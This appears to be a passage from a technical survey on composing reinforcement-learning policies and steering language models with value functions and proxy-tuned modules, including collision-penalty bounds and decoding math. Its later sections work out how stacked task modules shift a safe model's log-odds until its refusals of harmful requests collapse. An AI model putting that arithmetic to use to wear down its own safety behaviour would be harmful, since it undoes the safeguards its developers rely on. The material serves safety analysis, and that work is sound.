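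With D = 5 and B = 20, a collision penalty of K = 10 guarantees only that the robot averages at most 2.5 collisions per run. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the limit to 0.025, or 25 collisions in 1,000 runs. Small regret alone does not guarantee few collisions, because the limit is still B/K when D is zero.

Two details make these numbers less reassuring. N is a discounted count, so with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision. K is the penalty after averaging. If the avoidance module was trained with a penalty of 1,000, averaging it with one other module reduces K to 500, and with nine others to 100.

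*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a penalty has to be when a single agent learns the whole task, for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds the range of the ordinary rewards, multiplied by the longest expected time to finish and divided by a measure of how much the agent's actions control the outcome. The best policy then minimizes the chance of ending in an unsafe state. For example, if rewards range from −1 to 0, a run can last 50 steps and the agent has full control, any penalty above 50 is enough.

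*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar rule for discounted rewards. The required penalty rises with the number of steps between when an accident becomes unavoidable and when it happens, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

Both rules describe the optimal policy for a reward without an entropy bonus. A composed policy is generally not optimal, and a maximum-entropy policy still gives some probability to penalized actions, so a developer who combines modules would need a larger penalty than these rules give.

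Raising K has a drawback, because a larger penalty makes the avoidance policy sharper and can reduce its overlap with the stacking policy. In the example with three routes, if the penalty becomes so large that the avoidance policy never goes straight ahead, the gap rises from 0.56 to 0.80. It rises no further because the stacking policy still takes one of the two detours 20% of the time. If the stacking policy took a detour only once in a million times, the gap would reach 6.9.

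If the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions and the stacking policy gives each one some probability, D eventually stops growing, so (D + B)/K still approaches zero as K increases. With continuous torques, D may keep growing, because the avoidance policy can keep narrowing around a single torque. Very large penalties also slow learning, as *ROSARL* reports for a grid world with lava.

### Penalties and filters on newer robots

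Many newer robot policies start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a short sequence of movements. Developers can combine such policies without retraining them. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) does this by taking a weighted average of the corrections each policy would make at each step.

In *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies*, Guo and Kavraki (2026) add only a safety term to a policy that had seen no obstacles during training. Their method, NUDGE, uses a map of the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle. At each refinement step, it shifts the planned movements in the direction that most reduces a collision cost. The size of this shift acts much like the weight of a safety module.

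In one simulated test, a robot arm had to move its tip along the surface of an imaginary sphere while avoiding a box. Guo and Kavraki ran each method 200 times with the same starts, goals and obstacles. They also tested RAIL, a filter that checks each planned movement and replaces an unsafe one with a safe stop.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|
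| No obstacle avoidance | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| NUDGE, strength 0.01 | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| NUDGE, strength 0.04 | 10.0% | 66.5% |
| NUDGE, strength 0.07 | 2.5% | 71.5% |
| RAIL filter | 0.0% | 37.5% |

Across the range tested, putting more weight on safety reduced collisions and improved the success rate. The robot still collided in five runs at the strongest setting, but it never collided with the filter. However, the filter had a much lower success rate because it often left the arm stuck or moving back and forth.

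The difference was greater in a simulated pick-and-place task with three obstacles. With NUDGE, the robot completed 13% of the runs and touched an obstacle during 14% of the recorded steps. With the filter, it touched no obstacles but completed no runs, although some of these scenes may have had no collision-free solution.

Guo and Kavraki also tested NUDGE on a real UR5 arm, which moved cubes into a container while a person kept moving a foam obstacle through its path. The arm completed 62 of 82 trials without touching the obstacle or the container. Without NUDGE, the same policy completed 3 of 18 trials and collided in 13. The improvement is large, and a moving obstacle is a harder test than the fixed Lego tower of 2018. However, NUDGE has no proven limit on its collision rate, and Guo and Kavraki leave a formal safety guarantee to future work.

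## Two tasks whose policies agree now and conflict later

Averaging worked for the block-stacking robot because the two policies stayed compatible all the way to the target. Hunt and colleagues built tasks they call "tricky", where the policies agree for most of the journey and conflict only when the agent arrives.

### The tricky tasks

In the simplest version, an agent moves diagonally on an 8 × 8 grid and the task never ends. Each of two modules has its own rewarded area in the bottom-left corner, worth 1 per step to that module and nothing to the other. An area in the top-right corner is worth 0.75 per step to both.

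Each module's best policy is to go to the bottom left, where it can earn 1 per step, rather than to the top right, where it would earn 0.75. But if the combined reward is the average of the two modules' rewards, the agent can earn only 0.5 per step in the bottom left, because it cannot stand in both areas at once. The best joint policy is therefore to go to the top right. Averaging the Q-functions still favors the bottom left, because each Q-function, and so their average, is based on earning about 1 per step there.

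Hunt and colleagues compared averaging with three other methods. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) estimates how much combined reward each old policy would earn and follows the best one at each step. Divergence correction learns how much averaging overestimates each action's value and subtracts the excess. As a baseline, they trained a conditional Q-function, a network that directly learns the values for every weighting of the two rewards.

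The grid experiments used three pairs of tasks. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, averaging produced an agent that could not commit to either side, while GPI did well. When the tasks were "left" and "up", which the agent can do together, averaging did well, but GPI did not consistently reach both goals. Both methods did poorly on the tricky pair. Divergence correction found the optimal policy for all three pairs.

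The researchers then repeated the tricky task with four simulated bodies. The table shows whether each method moved each body to the target that both modules reward.

| Body | Averaging | GPI | Conditional Q-function | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arm with five joints | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| Jumping ball | No | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
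| Four-legged "ant" | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Randomness probably helped GPI succeed with the ball and the ant. GPI's performance depended noticeably on the temperature, and a more random policy sometimes reaches the shared target by chance, which gives GPI a value for going there.

Divergence correction was the only method that worked with all four bodies, but for the arm and the ball, the training data included experience collected by an extra policy trained to reach the shared target. All the methods learned from the same data, so the comparison is fair. But a developer who downloads two modules may have no data from places that neither module visits.

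### A two-step example

A smaller example shows where the error comes from. At temperature 1 and with no discount, an agent chooses between Enter and Stay. Stay is worth 2.0 to both modules. Enter leads to a second choice, between actions A and B. A is worth 2.197 to the first module and 0 to the second, and B is worth 0 to the first and 2.197 to the second. The first module's policy picks A with probability 90%, and the second module's picks B with probability 90%. The state after Enter has a soft value of ln 10, or 2.303, to each module.

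Both modules prefer Enter to Stay by the same amount, so their policies for the first choice are identical. Averaging their Q-functions gives Enter the same value, 2.303. But under the combined reward, each later action is worth only 1.099, so the true soft value of Enter is ln 6, or 1.792, which is below the 2.0 for Stay.

| Method | Value given to Enter | Probability of Enter | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
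| Averaging | 2.303 | 57.5% | 0.032 |
| GPI | 1.424 | 36.0% | 0.016 |
| Divergence correction | 1.792 | 44.8% | 0 |

The regret from averaging is small here because the policy is quite random at temperature 1. If the temperature falls towards zero while the rewards stay the same, the averaged policy always enters and earns 1.099, although Stay would earn 2.0.

Comparing the two policies at the first choice would not reveal the problem. If the second module were a safety module, a developer who checked only that choice would conclude that the modules were fully compatible.

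### Correcting the average

Divergence correction is exact in principle. Let b be the weight on the first module's reward and 1 − b the weight on the second's. Hunt and colleagues proved that the optimal soft Q-function for the combined reward is

Q* = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C

where C is the function that this update eventually settles on, starting from zero:

C(s, a) ← −αγ × the expected value of log Σ π₁(a'|s')^b π₂(a'|s')^(1−b) exp(−C(s', a')/α)

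The sum covers all actions a' in the next state s'. The proof starts with the averaged Q-function and repeatedly applies the standard soft Q update for the combined reward. Each update yields the averaged Q-function minus the current C. Since these updates converge to the optimal Q-function, the average minus the final C must be optimal. The theorem does not require deterministic transitions or goals that differ only at the end.

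In the example, nothing happens after the second choice, so C is zero there. With equal weights, the correction for Enter is −log(√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9)) = −log 0.6 = 0.511. Subtracting this from 2.303 gives the true value, 1.792. The correction for Stay is zero.

Now suppose an earlier action leads to the choice between Enter and Stay. The policies agree perfectly on that choice, but the earlier action still needs a correction, because 57.5% of the averaged policy's probability goes to Enter:

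−log(0.575 × exp(−0.511) + 0.425) = 0.261

Haarnoja and colleagues' bound would use the full 0.511, because it assumes the agent always moves towards the most disagreement. The exact correction is smaller because the agent can choose Stay.

### What must be learned

On a large task, nobody can calculate C for every state, so Hunt and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it from the state, the action and the weight b. They picked a random b for each update, which let them reuse the same experience for every weighting. This training needs the two modules' Q-functions and records of which states follow which actions, but the rewards of both tasks don't have to be recorded together, which is useful if different developers trained the modules.

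The theorem extends to any number of modules, but learning the correction becomes harder as modules are added. Describing the weighting takes one number for two modules and nine for ten. If a developer chooses weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings of two modules, 66 of three, 1,001 of five and 92,378 of ten. A network has to be accurate across the whole range, though it doesn't have to learn each weighting separately. Corrections for pairs of modules do not generally add up to the correction for a larger group, so adding a module later requires more training. A developer who fixes the weights in advance needs only one correction, but has to learn a new one whenever the weights change.

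For two modules, it takes less computation to learn C only for equal weights and approximate it for other weights by multiplying by 4b(1 − b). The derivation assumes that both policies are bell curves of the same width and that the correction is the same for every action. Neither is generally true, but the approximation can still be close. In the example with b = 0.8, it gives 0.327, while the exact correction is 0.308. In the tests, it did almost as well as the full method except on the point mass, where using GPI's estimate whenever that was higher fixed most of the problem.

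### Generalised policy improvement

GPI avoids learning a correction by doing something simpler: it estimates how much each existing policy would earn under the new reward, usually with successor features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combined successor features with GPI for transfer between tasks.

Suppose every reward of interest is a weighted sum of some measured features φ, such as distance travelled and number of collisions. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

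ψ(s, a) = the expected value of φ now + γφ one step later + γ²φ two steps later + ...

For a reward with weights w, the policy's ordinary Q-value is then ψ(s, a) · w, so evaluating the policy under new weights requires only a new dot product. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) showed that the features can also be the rewards of the training tasks.

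Hunt and colleagues extended this to maximum-entropy policies by including the future entropy in ψ. If Qᵢ is the soft Q-value of old policy i on the combined reward, the composed policy is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)/α)

They proved that this policy is worth at least as much as every old policy on the combined reward, in every state. Averaging doesn't guarantee this. GPI does because its estimates are always achievable. The agent could take the action and then follow the old policy that the estimate came from, and choosing again at each later step can only match or improve on that value.

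This also makes GPI too cautious. In the example, it values entering as if the agent would then keep to one module's 90/10 split. That policy gets 1.099 from the combined reward and an entropy bonus of 0.325, which gives the 1.424 in the table. An even split would have a bonus of 0.693. In the tricky tasks, neither old policy heads for the shared target, so GPI may not assign a high value to going there. The agent can stay in the corner that gives a reward of 0.5 per step without breaking GPI's guarantee.

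The floor is also lower when the Q-values are estimates. For ordinary GPI without entropy, *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states that an error of up to ε in each Q-value lowers the floor by 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the floor drops by 2.

GPI also assumes that a single agent makes the decisions. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, studied teams in which each agent applies GPI to its own modules. They proved that the team can do worse than every joint policy it started with, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions. This can happen because each agent's estimates are based on its teammates' old policies, but the teammates have changed their policies too. The guarantee holds again if the whole team switches between joint policies together, but then the team can use only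 combinations it was trained on as a whole.

### Why the floor does not protect the safety part

GPI's guarantee applies to the total combined reward, so a composed policy can meet it by gaining task reward while losing some safety. The composed policy can even cause harm that none of the old policies caused.

Suppose a developer trains one module to deliver parcel A on time and another to deliver parcel B on time. Each module assigns a penalty of 10 if its parcel is late and 1 if the robot hits something. The robot can take one of three routes, and the temperature is close to zero.

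| Route | Parcel A module | Parcel B module | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B late | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| B first, A late | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Shortcut with a collision | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither module's policy collides with anything, and each earns −5 on the combined reward. GPI takes the shortcut and collides on every run, but it earns −1, so it easily meets its guarantee. Divergence correction would take the same route, because the shortcut is optimal for the combined reward. Both modules penalized collisions and avoided them when used alone, but the penalty was too small to outweigh the shortcut's benefit under the combined reward.

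Feng and colleagues therefore keep the safety values separate. Their method chooses the action that maximizes task value plus λ times safety value, adjusting λ to meet a required safety level. In the parcel example, a weight above 5 on collisions would make the robot take one of the longer routes. They tested the method on a grid with traps, a simulated arm and a simulated robot moving through hazards, and it generally had fewer failures than the other methods. On the grid, adjusting λ led to fewer failures than ignoring safety or adding a safety penalty to the reward.

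This is still not a prohibition, because the requirement applies to the expected amount of safety and the method can only estimate the right λ. The method also requires a safety score for each old policy. A module trained elsewhere may come without one, in which case someone has to measure its behaviour before GPI can take safety into account.

### The same error in language models

Multiplying two language models' probabilities at each token is equivalent to averaging their Q-functions. This can give a different result from multiplying their probabilities for whole replies, because both models may give a token high probability but give very different probabilities to the text that follows it.

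Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They combined its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who were also authors. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy", which starts with words that are likely after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". The researchers then asked the model directly for a favourite "physicist and author" and compared its probabilities for 200 completions with those from each method. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-completion method and 0.090 for the token-by-token method.

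Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, identify the missing term as a counterpart of Hunt and colleagues' correction. In one of their examples, the same 90/10 conflict follows one of two first tokens. Multiplying token by token chooses that token 62.5% of the time instead of the correct 50%.

To correct the error without training another network, the program writes several complete replies and records how much the models' predictions overlap at each token. It starts with one reply and considers the others in turn. A new reply with more total overlap always replaces the current one, while a reply with less overlap replaces it only sometimes. In the example, considering one extra reply reduces the 62.5% to 53.1%.

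The researchers also combined a helpfulness adapter and a harmlessness adapter on a small Google Gemma 4 model. With 17 candidate replies per prompt, the correction raised the harmlessness score by 0.042 to 0.090 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.077 to 0.114, depending on the weights. These are raw scores from automatic reward models, so they don't show how many harmful replies the correction prevented. The weighted total of the two scores fell at two of the three weightings. The theory also takes into account how far the model drifts from its reference, so this drop doesn't contradict it.

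Long replies are a problem for this method because it can choose only from the replies it has generated. If a reply consists of many independent repetitions of the 90/10 example, the number of candidates the correction needs to remove a substantial part of the error grows exponentially with the reply's length. A hundred repetitions would need roughly 25 candidates, and a thousand roughly 10¹⁴.

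## Steering a language model's next token with a separate value function or a small tuned model

A developer can add a skill to a large language model without changing its weights by using a smaller module to adjust its next token. The module may be a value function, which predicts the reward of the finished reply from the part written so far, or a small tuned model. Such a module can make an unsafe model safer, but it can also make a safe model answer requests it would have refused.

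### Adding a value function to the logits

Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) multiplies the value function's estimate for each possible next token by a weight λ and adds the result to the frozen model's logit for that token.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the frozen model would start its reply with "Sure" 70% of the time, "I" 20% and "Here" 10%. The reward is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. The value function predicts 0.2 after "Sure", 0.9 after "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and 0.3 after "Here". With λ = 4, the program adds 0.8, 3.6 and 1.2 to the three logits. This raises the probability of "I" to 79.5% and lowers the probability of "Sure" to 16.9%.

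Mudgal and colleagues give two ways to train the value function. In the first, the frozen model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict the final score from every unfinished version of each reply. The second uses the fact that the value of an unfinished reply equals the average value one token later, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. The value function can then learn from its own predictions and from text that the frozen model did not write.

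They steered a small version of PaLM 2, a Google model, towards helpful and harmless replies. Adding values token by token brought little improvement. Drawing several short blocks of text from the frozen model and keeping the one with the highest value worked much better, though drawing several complete replies and keeping the best one worked better still. The value functions were fairly inaccurate, picking the reply that people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

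Mudgal and colleagues found that a value function trained for one PaLM 2 model also worked on two others without retraining, which is encouraging for using modules trained for a different model. But they saw alignment methods improve safety inconsistently, and they advise extreme caution in applying these methods to safety.

### Combining several value functions

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same rule. To save computation, the method computes values for only the k tokens most likely under the frozen model and gives every other token the average of those k values.

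Unlike soft Q-functions, values of this kind add up exactly, because each is the average reward over replies finished by the same frozen model. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so adding two separately trained value functions gives the correct value function for the summed reward.

Han and colleagues used value functions to improve a Llama model's summaries. They trained one for accuracy to the source, one for covering the main ideas and one for conciseness, and combined them with equal weights only while the model was generating text. All three scores improved. The combination did better than a model trained on the sum of the rewards, and better than averaging the weights of three models trained on one reward each.

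The three goals were compatible, since a good summary can meet all of them. Mudgal and colleagues combined two goals that conflict. Steering towards helpful and harmless replies also made replies longer. Adding a length penalty kept the replies at their original length, but they won fewer comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The accuracy of the parts also limits the accuracy of the sum. When Han and colleagues increased the training data for a value function from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the steered model's reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

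### Values that account for later steering

Although these values add up exactly, they answer a slightly wrong question. They predict how well the frozen model would finish the reply, but the steered model will be the one finishing it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, showed that the best policy under a KL penalty on whole replies requires a different value:

Q(x, y) = η log E[exp(r/η)]

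Here x is the text so far, y is the next token and η is the temperature. E is the average over the replies that the frozen model might write after y. Taking the exponential before averaging gives much more weight to the best of these replies, because the steered model will be able to select them.

In one of their examples, going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 5% under the frozen model and otherwise nothing. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding favours left, and more strongly as the temperature η falls. At η = 0.1, the correct values are 0.1 for left and 0.70 for right. If the frozen model chooses each side half the time, controlled decoding goes left 62% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the optimal policy.

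Zhou and colleagues trained a value function with one billion parameters to predict the distribution of rewards and compared it with controlled decoding on two sets of math problems. The table gives accuracy in percent and the KL divergence from the frozen model.

| Test and frozen model | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, controlled decoding | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
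| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was slightly more accurate and changed the model far less. A value function of the same size also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. A small KL divergence makes it more likely that the steered model keeps what the frozen model already does well, including refusing. But these figures come from mathematics problems, and the divergence on harmful requests could be quite different.

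The correct values for single modules no longer sum to the correct value for the combined reward. Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to continue with A or B, and one module gives a reward of 1 only for A and the other only for B. The combined reward is then always 1. The plain averages are 0.5 each and sum to 1. At η = 0.1, the values from the formula above are 0.93 each and sum to 1.86, because each is calculated as if the steered model will write the continuation its own module rewards. Hunt and colleagues' divergence correction removes this overestimate. A developer therefore has to choose between values that are correct for a single module and values that can be summed without error.

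There is little evidence about which choice is better in practice. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe value-based methods for language models as largely unexplored.

### Borrowing the difference between two small models

Proxy-tuning needs no separate value function. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a small model that exists in a tuned and an untuned version and apply the difference to a large untuned model:

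new logits = large model's logits + tuned small model's logits − untuned small model's logits

The models must share a vocabulary. For each token, the program multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If tuning raises the small model's chance of refusing from 10% to 90%, it multiplies the odds of refusing by 81. Applying the same factor to a large model that refuses 20% of the time raises its odds from 0.25 to 20.25, so it refuses about 95% of the time.

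The researchers tested this by using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to steer the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. ToxiGen gives a model a list of hateful statements and measures how often its reply is toxic. For TruthfulQA, they scored both multiple-choice and free answers, counting a free answer as successful if it was true and informative. All figures are percentages, and "direct" is Meta's chat model of the same size as the steered model.

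| Measure | 13B untuned | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B direct | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 70.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 38.6 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 49.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Free answers that were true | 56.9 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 60.0 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
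| Free answers that were informative | 90.7 | 91.4 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 93.8 |

Across these tests and two of general ability, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B, but the share varied widely between tests. At 70B, proxy-tuning closed the whole gap in toxicity but only about half the gap on mathematics problems, where it raised the score from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the directly tuned model.

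This was a strong result for 2024, when many developers could not afford to tune a 70B model. The untuned models had no safety to lose, so the module supplied all of it. The tests also did not include a search for prompts that would break it.

Some of the gain in truthfulness may come from caution. When the researchers increased the weight on the difference between the small models, answers became steadily more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at a weight of 0.4. They suggest that stronger tuning makes the model decline to answer more often. The words that proxy-tuning promoted most included "provide", usually in "I cannot provide", and "common", in "is a common myth".

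The same trade-off appears in later work. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a safe model's logits into another model's, even if their vocabularies differ. On Llama 3.1 8B, doing this for only the first three tokens raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests by 62.3 points, to 92.7%. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to steer one with 13 billion. Giving the small model a large fixed weight severely damaged the larger model's usefulness, and a small fixed weight did not make it safe enough, so the method switches between decoding rules.

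Proxy-tuning and value functions are closely related. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* that the logarithm of the ratio between a tuned and an untuned model's probabilities acts as an implicit value function, measuring how much the expected reward has changed since the start of the reply. In their tests, implicit values worked better than directly trained value functions for steering single tokens, but worse for choosing among longer chunks of text.

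### Adding task modules to a safe model

A developer can also start with a safe model and add modules for other tasks. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, improving the larger model's results on six tests of mathematics, science and coding by a relative 21.5%. These tests do not measure whether the larger model still refuses harmful requests.

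The effect on refusals follows from the rule for adding scores. For a single choice between refusing and complying, let P₀ be the safe model's probability, Qᵢ the score from module i and wᵢ its weight. The composed probability of each option is proportional to

P₀(option) × exp(Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(option)/β)

Dividing the expression for refusing by the one for complying removes the rescaling factor. Taking logarithms then gives

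log-odds of refusing = safe model's log-odds + Σ wᵢ (Qᵢ(refuse) − Qᵢ(comply))/β

Each module adds its own weighted preference to the log-odds, whatever the other modules do. If the safe model refuses with probability 0.99, its log-odds of refusing are ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. Suppose each module shifts them by 2 towards complying.

| Modules added | Log-odds of refusing | Probability of refusing |
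|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 0.20 |

The first module lowers the refusal rate by 6 points, the second by 29 and the third by 45. A developer who tested each module alone with the safe model would measure a 93% refusal rate each time and might approve all three. The developer could predict the combined drop by measuring each module's shift in log-odds and adding the shifts. Giving each module a weight of one third would keep the refusal rate at 93%, but would also cut each module's effect on its own task to a third.

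A model can reply in more than two ways, but its first word often indicates whether it will refuse or comply. *GradShield* (2026) treats "I" as the start of a refusal and "Sure" as the start of compliance. When the researchers fine-tuned several models on harmful data, a score based on these first words began to fall just as the attack success rate began to rise. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes a similar comparison at every token, using lists of words typical of refusing and complying. This method can also detect when a model starts to refuse but then complies.

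*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured the gap between the first-token logits for refusing and complying on 520 harmful prompts. Safety training widened this gap by an average of 5.0 units in one model family, 11.4 in another and 11.6 in a third. Three modules that each push 2 units the other way would cancel the smallest of these shifts, and six would cancel the largest. On some prompts, the gap is much narrower than average.

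A mathematics module may have no preference for complying with harmful requests, but if all its training examples reward giving an answer, it could easily favour words that begin one, which would push the larger model towards compliance. Modules can override a large model's habits. Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a small model on mathematics solutions that ended with four hash symbols and the answer. When this model steered larger models that had not been trained on the format, they used it in more than 99.7% of their replies.

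A developer can add a safety module to counteract this. In the example, a module that shifts the log-odds by 6 towards refusing would restore the original 99%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets the weight on safety automatically, using a small calibration set and a model that scores how harmful a reply is. For methods that steer single tokens, the paper presents this as a heuristic, with no exact guarantee that the safety constraint holds. The right weight also depends on the other modules, so the developer would have to recalibrate it after adding one.

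### A limit on what the modules can change

The size of the modules' scores limits how much damage they can do. Let S(y) be the weighted sum of their scores for a complete reply y, and suppose it always lies between m and m + R. The composed policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β)

The exponential in the numerator is at most exp((m + R)/β). Z is an average of these exponentials under the safe model, so it is at least exp(m/β). Dividing one by the other and adding up all the replies that belong to some event E gives

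π(E) ≤ exp(R/β) × π₀(E)

The probability of any event, such as a harmful reply or a lie, can therefore grow by at most a factor of exp(R/β), and so can its odds. With the three modules above, R/β is 6 and the factor is 403. For the 1% chance of compliance, the limit on probability is 403%, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 100%. The limit on odds gives a maximum of 80%, which is exactly the chance of compliance in the example.

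The limit is useful only if the safe model's failures are very rare or the modules are weak. Zhou and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1 for their mathematics tests, so exp(R/β) is about 22,000. With such a module added, the limit would guarantee a compliance rate below 0.1% only if the safe model alone complied less than once in 22 million attempts. The actual increase would be smaller unless the module gave compliant replies much higher scores than refusals.

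R here is the range for complete replies. If a program adds scores at every token and those scores do not come from the exact values of one reward, the limit applies to each token separately and the factors multiply across tokens. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that a policy that changes each token's probability by at most a factor of 2 can still make some reply of H tokens 2^H times as likely.

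Choosing among candidate replies limits the risk of a harmful one, however the candidates are scored. If a program draws K complete replies from the safe model and keeps the one with the highest score, it can return a harmful reply only if the safe model wrote one. For a safe model that complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and K = 8, the chance is at most 7.7%, however many modules contribute to the score. If the program chooses one block of text at a time instead, the risk arises again at every block. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) steered models by choosing among candidate continuations. The chosen objective improved while scores on the others stayed close to their original levels, as one would expect from a method that can only select from what the frozen model already writes.

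### Why language models have no veto

If the safe model gave a reply a probability of exactly zero, no module with finite scores could make the combined system produce it. The safe model would then have a veto, like the obstacle module in Urain and colleagues' robot tests.

Language models do not produce such zeros, because softmax turns logits into probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive. Training also discourages tiny probabilities. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that the penalty for a word in the training text grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so the model learns to leave some probability on unlikely words. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) points out that models even give some probability to token sequences that can never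 occur in properly encoded text.

A program can set tokens' probabilities to zero afterwards, but the order of steps matters. If it removes the safe model's least likely tokens before adding the modules' scores, those tokens stay excluded, but if it adds the scores first, a module can raise a token above the cutoff. In Han and colleagues' method, a token outside the safe model's top k remains possible, but the module cannot favor it over the others outside the top k, because they all receive the same average value.

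A model that cannot begin a harmful reply with "Sure" can begin it with "Here", so blocking tokens does not necessarily block harmful replies. A veto works well for rules that a program can check on unfinished text. For example, Rohatgi and colleagues had a model write sentences without the letter "e", which only requires rejecting every token that contains one. No comparably simple check exists for dangerous advice or deception, so a developer has to rely on a learned estimate.

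### Small errors over long replies

Learned estimates are never exact, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors can build up over a long reply. In their first example, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely, and the goal is to avoid c. A perfect value function would make a and b equally likely at every step. Suppose the estimated value, which is the exponential of the soft Q-value divided by the temperature, is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a. At a temperature of 0.1, this is an error of less than 0.01 in the Q-value.

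The program then chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The error on a single letter is small, but it recurs at every step. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. The proof shows that the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum.

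A late value estimate can be worse than a wrong one. In the second example, the value function's estimates are correct but arrive one token late. The estimate is then the same for every possible next token, so it does not affect the choice, and the steered model behaves exactly like the frozen one. A safety module that detected a harmful sentence only after the model had committed to it would fail in the same way.

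Implicit values, such as the ratio between a tuned model and the model it started from, do not amplify errors in this way because they are always the exact values of some reward, even if it is not quite the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why Liu, Zhou and colleagues found implicit values better for steering single tokens. The protection depends on applying the ratio to the model from which the tuning started. Proxy-tuning loses it by applying the ratio to a larger model, and multiplying the ratios of two modules generally loses it too.

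For other value functions, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a program that can backtrack by deleting the last token instead of adding a new one. It adds a token with probability proportional to the frozen model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the longer text. It deletes the last token with probability proportional to the estimated value of the current text. Half the time it does nothing, which the proof requires.

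If the value assigned to an unfinished text is too high, the program enters that text too often, but the inflated value also makes it back out more often, so the two effects cancel. The complete replies therefore have the right probabilities relative to each other, as long as the program can score them exactly.

If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the number of steps grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the length of the reply. The program may stop mid-reply and have to start again, which brings the total to about H³. For a fixed ε, a longer reply takes more computation but is no less accurate.

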